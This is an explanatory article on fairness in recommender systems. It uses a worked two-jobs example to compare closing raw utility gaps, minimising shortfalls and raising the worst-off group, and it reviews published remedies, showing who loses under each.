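Suppose the two-jobs site can't ask visitors what they are looking for, and its lawyers rule out separate weights for each group. It then has to show everyone the same job, and one group loses whichever job the site picks. The table compares both choices with showing each group its better job.

| | Job A for everyone | Job B for everyone | Each group's better job |
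|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to group 1 (80% of users) | 0.42 | 0.22 | 0.42 |
| Utility to group 0 (20% of users) | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Average utility | 0.372 | 0.232 | 0.392 |
| Raw gap, group 1 minus group 0 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 0.14 |
| Largest shortfall | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0 |

An engineer who wanted only to minimise the raw gap would recommend job B to everyone, even though it lowers average utility by 38% and is the worst option for four users in five.

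The site could close the gap completely by showing job A on a random fifth of visits and job B on the rest. Both groups would then average 0.26. Each member of group 1 would lose 0.16 and each member of group 0 would gain 0.08. Because group 1 is four times as large, its total loss would be eight times group 0's total gain.

### Utility has no common unit

All these comparisons assume that the two groups' utilities are on the same scale. If group 0's true weights were 0.4 and 1.6 instead of 0.2 and 0.8, its members would still prefer job B, but the figures would change.

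| Group 0's weights doubled | Job A for everyone | Job B for everyone | Each group's better job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to group 0 | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Raw gap, group 1 minus group 0 | 0.06 | −0.34 | −0.14 |
| Largest shortfall | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |

Recommending job A to everyone reduces the raw gap from 0.24 to 0.06 but raises group 0's shortfall from 0.10 to 0.20. The engineer whose target is the raw gap would now choose job A.

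A common way round this is to divide each person's utility by the most they could get, as Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) do in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*. If everyone is shown job A, group 0 gets 64% of its best utility on either scale. But the ratio still depends on where zero is set. If members of group 0 also got 0.10 from seeing any vacancy, the ratio would be 74%. Losing a third of a large benefit also lowers the ratio as much as losing a third of a small one.

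Whether a group gains or loses from a change doesn't depend on the scale. *PAFO* (2026), a method for training models that score content for users with different preferences, relies on such comparisons to find Pareto improvements, changes that make at least one group better off and no group worse off. Moving from job A for everyone to each group's better job is a Pareto improvement on any scale, but moving everyone to job B isn't. However, *PAFO* also defines a system as fair once no Pareto improvement remains. If the site must show everyone the same job, then job A for everyone counts as fair, because helping group 0 would hurt group 1.

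### Equal utility, small shortfalls or the worst-off first

The case for closing the raw gap is that people who give a service the same money, attention or data should get the same benefit from it. The raw gap can also reveal a problem that shortfalls miss. A music service that licenses few songs in a minority's language could give every listener the best list its catalogue allows, so that nobody has a shortfall, and still serve that minority badly. It would need to license more songs in that language, since no change to the ranking could help. The case for closing the raw gap is strongest when the outcome has a natural unit, such as hires.

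The main objection is levelling down, which *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) defines as making better-served groups worse off solely to reduce a disparity, with no direct benefit to anyone else. Once each group on the two-jobs site is shown its better job, the only way to close the remaining gap of 0.14 is to show group 1 its worse job, B, more often.

Levelling down can also happen unintentionally. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) simulates a platform that has to equalise how often men and women see certain high-stakes ads. When competition between advertisers had strong effects, the platform showed fewer of these ads overall, so men's utility fell and women's didn't change. When the platform also had to show as many of these ads as before, women gained, but men still lost and the platform was worse off too.

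Minimising shortfalls avoids levelling down, because making one group worse off never by itself reduces another group's shortfall. The argument for it is that a recommender should be judged on how it uses its catalogue, not on the most each group could get from that catalogue. But someone has to decide how to combine the groups' shortfalls. Minimising the average shortfall across users is the same as maximising average utility, since the best attainable utilities are fixed. On the two-jobs site, that means showing job A to everyone. Minimising the largest shortfall would mean showing job A on two thirds of visits, which leaves both groups 0.067 short of their best. If group 0's weights were doubled, minimising the largest shortfall would mean showing job A on half of visits.

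A third aim is to raise the group with the lowest utility, which *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) discusses as Rawlsian fairness, after the philosopher John Rawls. Levelling down can't help here either, but small gains for one group can require large losses for another. Under this aim, a site that had to show everyone the same job all the time would choose job B, because that would raise the lowest utility from 0.18 to 0.22. With group 0's weights doubled, it would choose job A. According to the survey, raising the worst-off group doesn't guarantee smaller gaps, although some studies found that both improved together.

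In practice, a company may settle for a minimum standard. The test in *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) flags a group only if its average nDCG is more than a set margin below the overall average. This tolerates small differences and never penalises a group for being ahead. But a company could pass by making everyone else's recommendations worse, which would lower the overall average. A fixed minimum nDCG would prevent this.

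Zhang, Fang and Sun (2026), in *Aligning Performance with Contribution*, argue that users who contribute more to training the model should get recommendations at least as good as those given to users who contribute less, partly to encourage people to share informative data. They reject equal service as the default, but they intend their principle to complement protections for demographic groups. They also want a minimum quality for everyone, since people may be inactive because they are new or value their privacy.

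Applied to demographic gaps, the principle could justify too much. Older Last.fm listeners use the service less, so worse recommendations for them would count as fair, even if they use it less because it serves them badly. A third of the contribution score also depends on how well the model already fits a user's behaviour, which tends to favour people with common tastes. (Another third, the size of the adjustments that the user's data cause in the model, may partly offset this.)

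### Searching for a fairer shared weighting

Hsu and colleagues accept that everyone will get the same weights and look for a set that doesn't strongly favour one group. No formula links the weights to users' utility, so they try one set on some users, measure the results and use the results to choose the next set.

Bayesian optimisation keeps the number of trials small. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the result for untried weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. The standard version then tries the weights with the highest expected improvement:

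EI(w) = E[ max(0, f(w) − f*) ]

Here f(w) is average utility with weights w, and f* is the best average so far. A result below f* counts as zero rather than as a loss, so the method may try weights whose effect is uncertain.

Maximising average utility favours the majority, so Hsu and colleagues add a second objective, an equality index called Deviation from Equal Representation. For k groups with average outcomes μ₁ to μₖ, the index is

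D = 1 − k ÷ (k − 1) × sum of (μ_g ÷ total − 1 ÷ k)²

where the total is the sum of the groups' averages. With two groups, this simplifies to

D = 1 − ((μ₁ − μ₀) ÷ (μ₁ + μ₀))²

The index is 1 when groups are equal and 0 when one group gets everything. The paper's main text instead describes the original index, which is 0 when groups are equal and rises with inequality. According to a footnote, the researchers reversed that index so that higher scores mean more equality.

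They prefer the index to the raw gap partly because it is scale-invariant, but the index stays the same only if everyone's utility changes by the same factor. On the two-jobs site, showing everyone job A scores 0.84, showing everyone job B scores 0.99, and showing each group its better job scores 0.96. Doubling group 0's weights changes these scores to 0.99, 0.81 and 0.98. In both cases, the highest-scoring option shows everyone the same job and leaves one group with a shortfall, even though showing each group its better job would leave none.

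The method plots each set of weights as a point, with average utility on one axis and the index on the other. The Pareto frontier is the set of points that no other point beats on both. The method tries the weights with the largest expected increase in the area under this frontier, a rule called expected hypervolume improvement. On the two-jobs site, job A for everyone and job B for everyone are both on the frontier, so the search would find both and the company would choose between them.

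Hsu and colleagues tested the method on film ratings from MovieLens, on clothing and electronics ratings from online shops, and on synthetic data. They always split users 80/20 into two groups with invented preferences. In the two shopping datasets, they also reversed one of the two outcomes, because the original outcomes tended to rise and fall together. The experiments therefore show how the method handles a conflict between groups, but not how common or severe such conflicts are.

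In each of a run's 20 rounds, the simulation retrieved 20 items for each sampled user and recorded the utility of the top-ranked one. Over 20 runs per dataset, the method scored significantly higher on the equality index than random weights or a search for average utility alone. On the electronics data, where almost any weights work fairly well, its average utility was slightly lower than that of random weights. The search for average utility alone also did worse than random weights on that dataset.

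On the electronics data, equality rose but average utility fell. This could mean that the majority lost a little and the minority gained, or that only the majority lost. Comparing each group's utility before and after the search would show which happened. A live site would also need to replace the invented preferences with an outcome it can observe, such as hires, and each round would expose real users to weights that might serve them badly.

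### Who paid in published remedies

Researchers have proposed many other ways to narrow gaps between users. In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) found 15 papers with such methods but could get only eight of the methods working. They tested them in the same way on MovieLens-1M and on 268 Last.fm listeners, with gender and age each reduced to two groups.

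The methods usually changed overall accuracy very little, and only a few narrowed the gaps substantially. Methods that improved one kind of fairness often didn't improve another. For instance, one version of Kamishima and colleagues' parity training cut the largest difference between the distributions of men's and women's predicted ratings on MovieLens from 0.056 to 0.032, but widened the gap in prediction error from 0.029 to 0.046. For age groups, the same method narrowed both gaps.

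Boratto and colleagues report the average nDCG and the gap between groups. Women make up 28.3% of MovieLens users, so we can calculate each gender's nDCG from these figures. The table gives the results for two methods, each applied to two standard recommenders.

| Method | Recommender | Men before | Men after | Women before | Women after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing the training data | ItemKNN | 0.151 | 0.142 | 0.113 | 0.112 |
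| Balancing the training data | UserKNN | 0.146 | 0.138 | 0.115 | 0.114 |
| Re-ranking | PMF | 0.129 | 0.127 | 0.109 | 0.112 |
| Re-ranking | NCF | 0.125 | 0.124 | 0.107 | 0.109 |

Balancing the training data by gender narrowed the gap only by lowering men's scores, which fell by more than 5% while women's didn't rise. The method, from the 2018 audit by Ekstrand, Tian and colleagues, samples the ratings so that both genders are equally represented. This discards many of the men's ratings but gives the system no new information about women.

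Re-ranking did help women, and men lost less than women gained. The method comes from *User-oriented Fairness in Recommendation* (2021), which used it to narrow the gap between more and less active users. It picks items from each user's existing candidates to maximise predicted relevance while limiting the difference in accuracy between groups. In the original tests, the well-served users lost a little accuracy, but the much larger under-served group gained enough to raise overall accuracy. Limiting the gap couldn't have raised overall accuracy if the original lists had already been as accurate as possible, so part of the gain came from correcting poor rankings.

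Two other methods had much better results on Last.fm, cutting the gender gap in rating error by at least 75% and also reducing the overall error, but much of the apparent benefit came from fixing a weak starting point, as with Yao and Huang's penalties. They started from models with errors of 1.49 and 1.61, while the other untreated models had errors between 1.15 and 1.26. Treatment reduced the errors to 1.19 and 1.28, no better than several of the other untreated models.

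The smaller group isn't always the one that gets worse recommendations. On Last.fm, most recommenders served the smaller gender group better. One of the eight methods bases each user's recommendations on equal numbers of similar people from both genders. It changed a gap of 0.128 in the smaller group's favour into one of 0.072 in the larger group's favour, and average nDCG fell from 0.348 to 0.301.

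### Guarantees for items can fall on unfamiliar users

Fairness to sellers and creators can also make recommendations worse for users. Greenwood and colleagues study platforms that guarantee each item some exposure while making the worst-off user as well off as possible. The guarantees do users little harm when their tastes are diverse, because most items are somebody's favourite, but when tastes are alike the platform has to show people items that few of them want.

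Showing unwanted items to new users is convenient for a platform. It has no data on them, so it assumes they have average tastes. They therefore appear to have no strong favourites and to lose little from a poor recommendation.

Suppose a music service has three songs. Of its listeners, 40% value the first song at 1 and the third at 0.05, another 40% have the reverse preferences, and everyone values the second song at 0.1. The remaining 20% are new, with tastes split in the same way, but the service doesn't know who likes what, so it estimates that each of them values the first and third songs at 0.525. Without guarantees for songs, it would show new listeners one of those two, and their average utility would be 0.525. Under the strictest guarantee, it would always show them the second song, and their utility would be 0.1. Established listeners' average utility would fall from 1 to 0.68.

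Greenwood and colleagues prove that without guarantees, the worst-off user need lose no more than half of the utility they could otherwise have had when a platform misjudges new users' tastes. Under the strictest guarantees, that user can lose nearly all of it. Aiming to help the worst-off user doesn't prevent this, because the platform uses the same mistaken estimates to work out who is worst off.

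The extra harm didn't appear in their prototype, which recommends arXiv preprints to researchers based on their earlier papers. Each test used 200 papers and 500 researchers, and treated a random 10% of the researchers as new. Guarantees reduced the worst-off user's utility only slightly until they approached the strictest level. On average, they also didn't increase the harm from misjudging new users, which was already severe without them. The experiment didn't involve demographic groups, but the theory suggests that any group the platform knows less about could be more exposed to the extra harm.

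Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, found that guarantees leave average utility nearly unchanged only when each user gets a single recommendation. With ten recommendations each, the strictest guarantees cut average utility by 15–25%, depending on the dataset. They also tested sharing the loss more evenly by minimising it among the worst-affected groups, measuring each group's loss as the proportion of its best possible utility that it gives up. At the strictest setting they describe, with at most 18 groups, this means minimising the largest loss of any group.

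The method narrowed the differences between groups defined by taste, such as favourite film genres. The simulation treats the predicted preferences as correct, so it can't show what happens to groups whose preferences the platform misjudges. Without guarantees or other business constraints, everyone in this model could get their best list and no group would lose anything. The method therefore divides the losses caused by the guarantees, and it can't repair a recommender that already predicts badly for some groups.

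### Remedies that don't take from another group

Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, point out that good recommendations aren't usually scarce, since giving one listener an excellent playlist takes nothing away from another. Training a system to minimise differences in utility therefore makes users compete unnecessarily. Ekstrand and colleagues add that making a well-served user's results worse for the sake of fairness is arguably itself unfair.

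Shared weights are an exception, because groups with different preferences are best served by different weights. Jobs can be an exception too, since a vacancy that one applicant fills is no longer open to the others. The table applies the distinction to the main remedies.

| Remedy | Who may lose |
|---|---|
| Penalise differences between groups | The better-served group, possibly with no gain to anyone else |
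| Move shared weights towards the minority | The majority |
| Use separate weights for each group | Members whose tastes are unusual for their group |
| Choose weights by what each visitor wants to do | Visitors whose answers the site misreads |
| Collect better data on under-served users or retrieve more items for them | The company, which pays for the work |

Ekstrand and Pera recommend finding out why a group gets poor results before choosing a remedy. If a music service does badly in one region because it has poor information about local songs, improving that information could close the gap without changing the algorithm. If a service used mostly by adults doesn't suit children, the answer may be a separate product, such as Spotify Kids.

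When a system needs a formula for combining groups' utilities, they suggest one that rewards gains instead of penalising differences, such as the average logarithm of utility. This average rises whenever any group gains, and a given gain counts for more when the group has less. It also avoids part of the scale problem, because doubling one group's weights adds the same amount to every option's score and so doesn't change their order. On the two-jobs site, showing each group its better job ranks first on either scale, followed by job A for everyone and then job B for everyone. If the site has to show everyone the same job, job A still wins, so the formula doesn't help group 0.

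Some newer methods narrow gaps without lowering overall accuracy. *Counterfactual Graph Augmentation for Consumer Unfairness Mitigation in Recommender Systems* (2023) tested a method that alters the links between users and items that a recommender learns from. In most settings it reduced the difference in nDCG between groups and left overall nDCG the same or higher. The better-served group may still have lost accuracy, because a larger gain for other users could hide the loss in the overall figure. Most such tests also use fixed data. *Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* notes that, for recommenders built on language models, it is largely unknown whether improvements last once users react to the new recommendations.
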